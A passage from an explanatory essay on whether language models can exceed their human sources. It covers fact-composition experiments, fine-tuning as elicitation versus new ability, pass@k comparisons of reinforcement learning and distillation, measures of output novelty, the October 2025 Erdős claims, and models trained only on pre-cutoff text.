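Selection lets a model beat both the lawyer and the cryptographer overall, even though on each question one of the two does better than the model. Cunningham distinguishes four meanings of "superhuman". A computer might beat the average person, the average of everyone's answers, or the best single person, which is the same standard as transcendence. In the most demanding sense, it must beat the best answer anybody gives to each question. He thinks removing noise and combining specialists can easily achieve the first three. The fourth needs something more, and interpolation is one candidate.

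His mathematical example of interpolation also works for farming. One farmer has always used fertiliser and has harvested 15 tonnes with irrigation and 9 without, so this farmer knows that irrigation adds 6 tonnes. Another has always irrigated and has harvested 15 tonnes with fertiliser and 11 without, so this farmer knows that fertiliser adds 4. Neither has seen a field with no irrigation and no fertiliser. A model trained on both records can subtract both amounts from 15 and predict that such a field would yield 5 tonnes, which neither farmer could work out alone.

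The prediction is right only if the two effects are additive. If fertiliser does nothing on dry soil, the true harvest is 9 tonnes and the model is wrong, but neither record would show this. Cunningham's example assumes that the effects are additive. A model that combines real fields of research has to guess how they fit together, and sometimes the only way to find out is to run an experiment.

In 2023, Cunningham couldn't point to a clear question that a language model could answer and no human could. His best evidence was indirect. GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, although its training text contained only about 35 million Catalan words, so it could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. Such answers do combine Catalan with facts learned in other languages, but a translator with an encyclopedia could give them too.

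Abreu and colleagues tested the idea more directly with two-step questions. One expert might know which town a novelist comes from, and another might know who founded the town, but no expert knows both, so none can say who founded the novelist's home town. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3.2 family on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added up to 80,000 two-step facts, each entirely within one expert's knowledge, to teach the model the form of the question. They then asked it two-step questions that required combining facts from two experts' areas.

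Shortcuts, such as naming the person or country that most often appears with the second relation, would have scored 20%. The model scored 34% with all 80,000 examples. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised this to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so in most cases it had both facts it needed but failed to combine them.

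Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-step examples. The researchers suggest that, as with the table of sums, learning a general rule eventually becomes more efficient than storing every answer. But experts can supply only a limited number of these examples, because each expert knows a limited number of pairs of linked facts.

Letting the model write out its reasoning helped far more. When it could name the town before naming the founder, it got over 60% of the cross-expert questions right. Each step was then a question that some expert had already answered, which, as Abreu and colleagues point out, turns generalisation back into selection. The ability is still useful because the model can combine two ordinary lookups into an answer that no expert could have given.

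### Why joining two facts is hard

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later examined why models struggle to combine facts without writing anything down. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, they trained a small network from scratch on invented facts. It learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step training questions. After long training, the network could reliably answer new two-step questions if both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. It made some progress when only the first fact was new to such questions, but stayed near chance when the second fact had only ever appeared alone.

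They traced the failure to where the network looks up facts. Its lower layers looked up the first fact correctly, which left the upper layers to look up the second. But the upper layers had learned only to pass on a finished answer, because the lower layers had always done the lookup for single facts. Running the information through the same layers twice let the network look up the second fact on the second pass, and it could then answer every type of two-step question in the test.

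Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard network answered almost no two-step questions correctly when the linking name (the town, in the example above) had appeared in no two-step training question. Two of their redesigned networks answered nearly all of these questions, but only if training rewarded the final answer alone. When the networks had to predict every token, as language models do, their accuracy rose and then fell, though they could still recall both facts.

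Even larger models have difficulty chaining facts together. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were born in the same years as them, so the model had to follow one link and then find a year. Guessing would score 33%. The best models scored about 50%, and most of that improvement over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first. The test shows that chaining facts is hard even when the prompt contains them all, though it doesn't measure whether a model can pool facts from its training text. Commercial systems now usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which avoids much of this problem.

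### Is the pooled knowledge usable?

There is a simple argument that a model trained to imitate people must be able to pool their knowledge to some extent. A large model retains more of Wikipedia and the scientific literature than anyone could, and it can use more programming languages than any programmer. A single prompt may draw on only as much as one person would know, but different prompts draw on different parts. The model would always be limited to one person's share at a time only if its knowledge were divided into human-sized portions that no prompt or further training could combine, which would be very odd in a network.

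A sceptic could still make the weaker claim that some knowledge may come out only when a prompt resembles the writing of a certain kind of person, and that no single prompt resembles every kind. The forum post *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* lists several possibilities. In one, the model estimates what kind of human wrote the prompt, then uses that person's knowledge and abilities while suppressing others. Fine-tuning could then move it towards a different kind of human but wouldn't easily produce something better than all of them. In another, the model contains a single very capable reasoner and a list of the limits that apply to each kind of writer. Fine-tuning might then only have to remove the limits. The post offers these as hypotheses, without experiments to distinguish between them.

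In the invented world, a fine-tuned model could recall facts from all the experts when asked plain questions, so their knowledge had not stayed separate. But the experts all wrote in the same few formats, which gave the model few clues to who was writing. Lawyers and cryptographers write quite differently from each other, which might keep their knowledge further apart. Even without that obstacle, the model was much worse at combining facts from two experts than at recalling them, and succeeded only about a third of the time unless it wrote out the steps.

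Abreu and colleagues also say their framework does not cover skill discovery. Every right answer in their tests follows from facts that some expert had written down. In the chess example, the brilliant move started with 1% of the vote because a few players had found it. A move no one had considered would start with almost no share of the vote, and lowering the temperature would shrink that share further. Go programs found such moves by playing them and seeing who won.

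## Does fine-tuning on excellent examples add ability or bring out ability already there?

At a low temperature, a model trained on everyone's chess games rarely plays a brilliant move that only one grandmaster in a hundred finds. Training the model further on her games alone might make it play the move more often. The move would be new in the sense that the model rarely played it before, but the base model would already have learned it from her games in the original data. Researchers call this elicitation, meaning that training gets a model to show an ability it already has. Training could instead teach the model something it could not do before.

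### A mixture of authors

On the elicitation view, a base model is a mixture of all the kinds of author in its training text. It continues a passage as the kind of author likely to have written it would. Fine-tuning on expert work gives experts more weight in the mixture.

Suppose excellent authors have a weight of 1% in the mixture and everyone else has 99%. Suppose also that each training example is ten times as likely to come from an excellent author as from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, each example then multiplies the odds on excellent authors by ten, so after n examples their weight is

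$$w_n = \frac{0.01 \times 10^n}{0.01 \times 10^n + 0.99}$$

If excellent authors have a certain insight 5% of the time and the rest have it 0.1% of the time, the model has it at a rate between the two, depending on the weight:

| Examples | Weight of excellent authors | Rate of the insight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 91% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 99% | 4.95% |

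Three examples make the insight about thirty times as common, even if none of them contains it, but only by making the model more likely to imitate excellent authors. No number of examples can raise the rate above 5%, because excellent authors have the insight no more often than that, and the model can at most imitate them all the time.

The insight could still be new to the field. If the model has learned how excellent authors work, it may be able to answer a question as they would have, even though nobody ever asked them.

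### Where real training departs from the example

Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the examples, and the result can differ in several ways from the idealised update, which applies Bayes' rule to a list of authors.

Fine-tuning may also raise the weight of authors who resemble excellent ones only in their prose. Suppose another 4% of the mixture consists of people who write exactly like excellent authors but have ordinary ideas. They would be just as likely to produce the examples, so training raises the weight of both groups together, and excellent authors end up with only a fifth of the total. The rate of the insight then levels off at about 1.1%. Choosing novels or papers for their quality can't easily prevent this, because the model is trained only on the text, and the prose may be much easier to recognise than whatever made the work good.

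Fine-tuning also differs from Bayesian updating in the effect of repetition. A Bayesian reasoner gets no new evidence from reading the same page twice, but fine-tuning usually goes through the examples several times, and each pass brings the model closer to reproducing them word for word.

The 5% ceiling is also specific to the example. Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of an author who starts at zero, but fine-tuning changes a network's weights and can teach it a name or method it has never seen. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the examples don't use. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely it follows the idealised update.

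### A thousand examples

The best-known early evidence that fine-tuning brings out existing ability came from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from online forums and how-to articles and the rest written mostly by the researchers themselves. People judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback in 65%.

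Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training mainly teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. This is close to the mixture account, with formats in place of authors. They also found that the loss on held-out text did not correlate with the quality of the answers, so they chose the final version of the model by hand.

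Trip plans and recipes are a weak test of ability, and two projects in 2025 repeated the experiment on competition mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 hard questions and had a Google model write an answer and a reasoning trace (a record of its working, including any false starts) for each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on the traces, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when they made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

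*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on MATH, an easier set of problems, after training on 817 examples. It suggests that a few hundred examples might bring out reasoning ability of any complexity if the original training supplied enough knowledge and the examples show how to use it.

Training on more examples added little. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on all 59,000 questions from which they had picked their thousand, and the model scored 53.3% on the AIME, or 16 of the year's 30 problems, against 15 with the chosen thousand. A thousand questions picked at random from the same pool gave only 36.7%, or 11 problems. The team concluded that the ability to reason was already in the model and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

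Both projects started from a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, probably with some reinforcement learning, so the ability might have come from that stage. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, ruled this out by starting from the base version of the same model. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solve all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and trained the base model on its solutions, including the wrong ones. The base model's score on the 2024 contest rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, using 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%.

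Success with a small number of examples is only indirect evidence that the model already had the ability, because even one reasoning trace can contain a lot of information. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the information itself by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use a given model. The program's length doesn't include anything already in the model, so it is an upper limit on the information the model lacked. The shortest programs generally held a compressed prompt with a few examples, longer ones held compressed training data, and the longest held changes to the weights.

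A program of 4,358 bits raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, from below 30% to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, far too little to add arithmetic and English to a model that had neither. In the mixture example, selecting the kind of author with a weight of 1% takes about 6.6 bits.

Critics of the hypothesis have pointed out that scores usually keep improving long after the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this, but answer that the amount of missing information depends on the target score. With a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, the same model reached 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. A smaller, three-billion-parameter model reached its best score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. So a few hundred bytes can bring out most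 of an ability, while the last part can require changing the whole network. Methods for primary-school arithmetic are also all over the web, whereas an ability that few people have may be much less complete in a base model.

### Counting attempts

A higher score on a single attempt can come from a new ability or from better aim, meaning that the model more often produces a solution it could already produce. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the model many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

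$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000. If fine-tuning has only made correct answers more frequent, the base model should catch up when both models get enough attempts, whereas a base model that lacks the ability stays behind however many attempts it gets. In the mixture example, the base model has a 77% chance of producing the insight within 1,000 attempts, and after three training examples the model needs only 32 attempts for the same chance.

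Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time. A second model solves each of them half the time. On a single attempt, the first model scores 60% and the second 50%, but with 256 attempts the first scores about 85% and the second 100%.

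A correct answer on this test can be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get any given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Failure is also hard to interpret. A model that has an insight in 0.15% of attempts has a 68% chance of missing it in all 256, and a researcher who stopped there would probably conclude that the model lacked the ability. Because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, "cannot" in these experiments always means "did not within a practical number of tries".

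### Reinforcement learning against distillation

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. It uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

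To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 such problems in one set. The team also found that the trained model's solutions were among the kinds that the base model was most likely to write, but they checked this on only two problems.

The same paper tested a distilled model with seven billion parameters, which had learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces. It solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning methods of the time mostly made models use existing ones more often.

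Part of the reason is how reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards the attempts that score above the group's average. If all of them fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so easier problems determine how the weights change. Kim and colleagues saw the effect on 18 test problems that a small base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model no longer solved three of them.

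But reinforcement learning did more than repeat the base model's successes. Kim and colleagues trained a small base model on its own correct answers, and its score on new problems rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained the same base model on correct answers from the version that had gone through reinforcement learning, it scored 74.2%, close to that version's own score. They conclude that reinforcement learning had produced better solutions than the base model could write. On the mixture account, the base model's correct answers come from many kinds of author, including some who got the right answer by a poor method, and reinforcement learning may instead have moved the model towards authors whose methods also work on other problems.

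Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did let models solve more problems. In their own experiments, they found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it a stronger model's reasoning for 20 of them, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models with seven or eight billion parameters. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

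A few dozen worked solutions were enough to get reinforcement learning started on problems from which the models had previously learned nothing. The method also changed which problems the models practised on, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the solutions. *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern from combining distillation with reinforcement learning throughout training. On hard problems, adding distillation tended to improve pass@32 more than pass@1.

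### What a stronger teacher supplies

A teacher model's solutions contain both a way of working and facts about mathematics, and either could have raised the distilled model's curve. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. They kept only the training questions that the base model had answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts, then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's correct solutions to those questions. They reasoned that these solutions would teach the model a better way of working without adding new knowledge. They compared the result with a public model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base on 800,000 of R1's responses.

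Both distilled models did better than the base model on a single attempt. With many attempts, the base model caught up with the one trained on familiar questions but not with DeepSeek's, which solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and no more within 512. The researchers conclude that distillation extends what a model can do only when it brings in new knowledge.

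The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to. DeepSeek's model was trained on at least 25 times as many examples, from a different teacher, and the gap on the AIME was four problems out of 30. The researchers infer from the number of responses, 800,000, that they contained new knowledge, but don't identify any fact or theorem that the base model lacked. More practice on harder problems might have had the same effect without adding knowledge.

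One experiment seems to fit this conclusion poorly. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 920 AIME solutions, and its pass@8 on a 2025 student competition rose from 10% to 65%, although the solutions could hardly have taught it much new mathematics. But eight attempts are too few to show that the base model would never have caught up. The comparison was also uneven, because the distilled model's answers to these problems averaged about 17,000 tokens and the base model's fewer than 1,000, so eight of the long answers contain as much text as about 137 of the short ones.

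*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which forcing new knowledge into a model through fine-tuning made its answers less consistent and increased the number of false statements. One plausible reason is that training a model to state facts it has no basis for also teaches it to make other confident claims without a basis. Research papers are full of facts that a base model lacks, so fine-tuning on a few hundred of them could teach it to sound like a researcher reporting results before it has learned much about the results.

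### Finished work and reasoning traces

The striking gains in mathematics came from fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which show the steps toward an answer. Novels, proofs and papers are finished work, and this difference affects what a model can learn to do in one attempt.

Suppose a proof depends on an unexpected step that a model proposes 0.1% of the time. If the model has learned from finished proofs, it writes down one step and continues as though it were right, so it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If it has learned from traces, it can propose a step, see that it leads nowhere and propose another. After 100 proposals, its chance of success is about 10% if the proposals are independent and it recognises the right one. Long reasoning therefore fits many attempts into a single answer. It can also take a model past the 5% ceiling in the mixture example, because an author who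 has an insight 5% of the time has a 64% chance of having it at least once in 20 tries.

After fine-tuning on the traces that Hu and colleagues used, the model often wrote words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which had hardly appeared in answers from the base model or the models trained by reinforcement learning. These words could be only a matter of style, so the researchers blocked the model from writing them. Its scores fell but stayed comparable, and it expressed doubt or changed course in other ways.

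Traces can be useful even when they end in the wrong answer. By Muennighoff and colleagues' automatic check, only 53.6% of the solutions in the thousand-example *s1* set were correct. If a model already knows the mathematics, examples of checking steps and correcting mistakes may help it more than another right answer. Fine-tuning also raised the score more than taking the majority answer from up to 64 attempts by the original model.

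If reasoning traces are what helps, someone with only finished work could try to write the missing reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter "teacher" model to do this. They gave it a problem and its solution, and had it write an explanation that leads from one to the other. The teacher's reward rose with the probability that a second model, the student, gave to the correct solution after reading the explanation. The reward fell if the explanation contained steps to which the student would have given a very low probability without seeing the solution. Without this penalty, the teacher could have earned a high reward by repeating the answer.

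Fine-tuning on a thousand of these explanations raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 60.0%. The same number of traces from DeepSeek R1, a far larger model, raised it to 46.7%, or four fewer problems. The researchers built their teacher from a seven-billion-parameter model that had solved only 10% of the same contest. The teacher's explanations therefore seem more likely to have brought out ability the much larger student already had than to have added so much new ability. But the teacher worked from correct solutions, and the researchers had first trained it briefly on reasoning from an existing dataset, so it didn't invent this way of writing by itself.

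The same method could in principle start from a published proof or paper, since computing the reward requires only a finished solution and a student model's probabilities. The explanation would be a plausible route to the result, but might be nothing like the one the original author took. It would also always reach the result, because the teacher model is given the answer at the start. A researcher has to decide when to give up on an idea without knowing the answer, and a model trained on such explanations would get few examples of this.

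## How can a new output be told from a reproduced one?

Text that a model rarely wrote before fine-tuning may still be copied or reworded from its training text. The simplest check looks for matching strings of words. Stronger tests compare meanings, score quality as well, or check whether anyone had already published the result. Only the last kind can show that a result is new to the field, since the others measure novelty relative to a body of text.

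### Matching strings of words

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured the share of token sequences of each length in a model's output that never occur in its training text. In their example, which uses letters in place of tokens, the training text is "hello" and "world" and the model writes "lloyd". One of the five letters is new, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both four-letter sequences. Short sequences nearly always occur in the training text and long ones hardly ever do, so the shares are hard to interpret without comparing them with those for human writing.

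Choosing that human writing turned out to be tricky. The team studied Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile, and first tried documents that the Pile's makers had held back from training. A quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, probably because the collection was full of duplicates. The team therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, compared with them as follows:

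| Length of sequence | New in the model's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model used slightly more unusual word pairs than people do, but it repeated long runs of words more often. Many of those runs were software licences and standard code, including the start of one licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Larger models repeated more than smaller ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cut the share of new ten-token sequences to 71%. A low temperature helped chess networks outplay the people they imitated, but it also makes text less original by this measure.

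The Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced, combines many lengths in one number. Let u(n) be the share of a text's words that belong to no matching sequence of n or more words. The index adds these shares up, starting from a chosen minimum length L:

$$\text{Creativity Index} = \sum_{n \ge L} u(n)$$

Professional writers and famous speakers scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference to its score. When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, the human lead in fiction grew from 52.2% to 102.5%, so some of the machine text that had looked new was reworded from existing text.

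Exact matching misses almost all rewording. If a student changes every fifth word of a stolen essay, no run of five words stays intact, so the essay could count as entirely new when a match must be at least five words long. Exact matching can also underrate new work, because a proof of an important new theorem may consist largely of stock phrases and so score as less original than a nonsense poem.

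Both projects tested models that developers have long since replaced, so the size of the gaps is now mostly of historical interest. Lu and colleagues also searched 900 million web documents in place of the models' actual training text. This search can show whether a phrase was on the web, but it could miss passages that a model recited from a private collection of novels used in fine-tuning.

### Matching meaning

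A paraphrase is easier to catch if a program compares meanings. An embedding turns a passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the nearest passage d in the training text C:

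$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d \in C}\big(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\big)$$

Here φ is the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In practice, the program finds the 100 most similar passages and compares them with the output in more detail. It then divides the similarity by the typical value for human writing that isn't in the training text. A score of 1 means the output is as close to the training text as such writing typically is, and a higher score means it is closer.

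The team applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training text. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human document, but its output was closer to the training text when it had no document to continue.

Gibberish has no close match in the training text, so this measure would rate it as very novel. Davydov and colleagues therefore ran three tests in which they kept only outputs that passed a check: correct answers to maths problems, correct answers to questions about popular misconceptions, and rewritten passages that overlapped enough with a reference version. Among these outputs, those from models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) were generally further from the original training text than those from their base models. This gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning can lead to new output, though the team doesn't know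 whether training on example answers or a later stage of training caused the change.

The filter makes the comparison less reliable than it looks. On the maths problems, the larger SmolLM2 base model had 394 correct answers and its instruction-tuned version had 649, so the two scores cover different problems. The additional problems may simply resemble less of the training text. The filter also let through at least one dubious answer. On the question of what happens if you swallow gum, the base model's answer that it is not harmful scored 4.88, while the tuned model's warning of a blocked digestive system scored 0.51. The reference answer is that the gum passes through. The paper counts both answers as correct and presents the second as an example of greater novelty, but that answer seems to be original only because it is misleading.

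Similarity of meaning is also a coarse measure for research. Two proofs can differ in a single step, which may be the discovery, and embeddings of the whole proofs would still be close together. The results may also not hold for models hundreds of times larger than those tested, since the largest had 1.7 billion parameters and the larger SmolLM2 models stayed closer to their training text than the smaller ones.

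### Scoring originality and quality together

Padmakumar and colleagues made quality part of the score instead of using it as a filter. They took o, the share of word sequences that appear nowhere in the model's training text, including the text used for fine-tuning, and q, a quality score from 0 to 1. Their measure of novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2\,o\,q}{o + q}$$

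An ordinary average would let a very high score on one side make up for a very low score on the other. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, as three invented texts show:

| Text | Originality | Quality | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| A recited classic | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| A decent new poem | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

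The new poem scores lower than both the gibberish and the recitation on the ordinary average, but about five times as high as either on the harmonic mean.

The researchers tested five open models on story endings, single lines of poetry, and problems that require using household objects in unusual ways. Larger models generally scored higher, mainly because they wrote better. On the household problems, increasing model size from one billion to seven billion parameters raised quality from 0.28 to 0.46 but barely changed originality.

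Further training after the base stage made more difference. In the only pair of models that could be compared, it raised poetry quality from 0.39 to 0.62 and the share of new five-word sequences from 41% to 71%. Novelty rose from 0.26 to 0.59, above the 0.36 of the human lines in the data set. On the household problems, the same model scored 0.56, below the 0.73 of the human solutions. Prompting had much smaller effects. Asking for novelty, or forbidding the model to reuse ideas from its earlier attempts, slightly improved the scores on stories and poems but made the household solutions worse.

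These results seem to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1%. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched the web. The training methods also differed. Because the evidence on one side comes from only one pair of models, it is hard to say whether such training usually makes wording more or less original, let alone how it affects the originality of ideas.

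The quality scores came from GPT-4o, which agreed only moderately with human raters (correlations of 0.53 to 0.62). Originality was still measured by unmatched strings of words, so a skilful paraphrase of an excellent published poem would score highly.

### The Erdős claims of October 2025

A claim that appears nowhere in the training text may be a discovery, or it may be false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as lying on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and notes that even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations. Someone has to check whether the claim is true and whether anyone has made it before.

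Posts by OpenAI staff in October 2025 show how the second check can go wrong. The researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 had solved one of the problems in Thomas Bloom's Erdős index by finding that someone had solved it about 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then posted that he and Mehtaab Sawhney had run thousands more queries and found solutions to ten problems listed as open, and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, presented this as GPT-5 having found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

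Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had only found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck acknowledged that "only solutions in the literature were found" but said this was still valuable because searching the literature is hard.

So the model had done what Bubeck's first post described, and people introduced the error as they repeated the claim. "Found a solution" can mean working one out or locating an existing one, and a list of open problems appears to contain only unsolved ones. None of the text measures would have prevented the mistake, because a model that explains an old paper in its own words can score as highly original.

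A literature search can refute a claim of priority by finding one earlier paper, but it can't confirm the claim by finding nothing, because the result may be in a thesis, be described in different terminology, or follow from a more general theorem in another field. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends searching papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the model could use. Models that are good at finding forgotten papers should improve these searches, provided the searches are done before a result is announced.

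### Questions from after the training cut-off

Another approach is to ask the model a question that researchers answered only after the cutoff date of its training text. The model shouldn't have read their answer, and having that answer makes the model's response easy to mark.

*Kosmos* (2025), about an AI system that analyses scientific data, sorts seven results partly by whether the system could already have seen them. Two reproduced discoveries that were either unpublished or appeared after the models' training cut-off, and that the system had not looked up during the run. A third reproduced a published finding that the system had not looked up either, though one of its models might have seen it in training. Two added new support to existing discoveries, one was a new method of analysis, and one was, by the paper's account, a medically relevant discovery that no human researcher had made.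 A record of what the system read during the run is essential, because a web search can find work published after the cut-off.

Even if a model has no web search, its training data may include a result that had not yet been formally published, because results often circulate first in talks and preprints. Fine-tuning can also reveal the answer, since a base model with a 2024 cut-off may be fine-tuned on papers from 2025 that cite or hint at it.

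Researchers can also apply a date cut-off to the documents rather than the model. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) generates research questions from papers up to a certain date and scores them by what the field did over the next five years. If the language model was trained on later papers, restricting the documents doesn't remove what it learned from them. The scoring also favours questions that became popular and gives no credit for an excellent question that nobody took up.

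Researchers can try to detect remembered answers by disguising the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports giving a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of scientific explanations and asking which one reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's account of moving bodies reinterpreted Lorentz's. The test used three historical episodes and two made-up ones. With the real terms, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless label, it was right in 48%, about what guessing would give. They conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling the history rather than judging the explanations.

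Results for individual cases varied more than the average suggests. The model answered the Einstein case correctly every time, even when it was disguised. On the two made-up cases, where the model should have had no history to recall, accuracy fell from 83% to 25% when they were disguised. The original names may therefore have helped the model understand the question as well as remember the answer. A disguised test needs a way to separate these two effects, such as replacing familiar terms with unfamiliar but meaningful descriptions.

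### Models that stop at a date

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. A success would be hard to explain as recall. The theory would also be new to the field as of 1911, so a historian could judge the result without searching for unknown papers.

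Several groups have built models of this kind, though none has passed the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a survey of them by the journal *Nature*. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one on text from before 1900, then described to it the evidence that led to quantum theory and relativity, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it. In most cases it failed, imitating the language of old physics, apparently without any understanding of how the phenomena were related.

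Hla also trained versions with reinforcement learning. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the training taught the model to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. Somebody who knows the later history chose those observations, and that choice gives the model a substantial hint even if it never sees modern text. A physicist in 1899 had to work out which of many odd results mattered.

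The largest such model described in detail is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The team tested whether it could learn to write Python, which was invented decades later, from a few examples in the prompt. Given 100 attempts per problem, it solved some, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

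That answer certainly did not appear in any text from 1930, and it suggests some understanding of what it means to reverse an operation. It also shows that an output can be absent from the training text and still be far from a discovery.

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Scanned books have wrong dates, modern introductions and added footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered for anachronisms, but talkie still contained information about Roosevelt's New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. To turn it into a chatbot, they used one modern Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold conversations with it, so modern ideas could also enter through this training.

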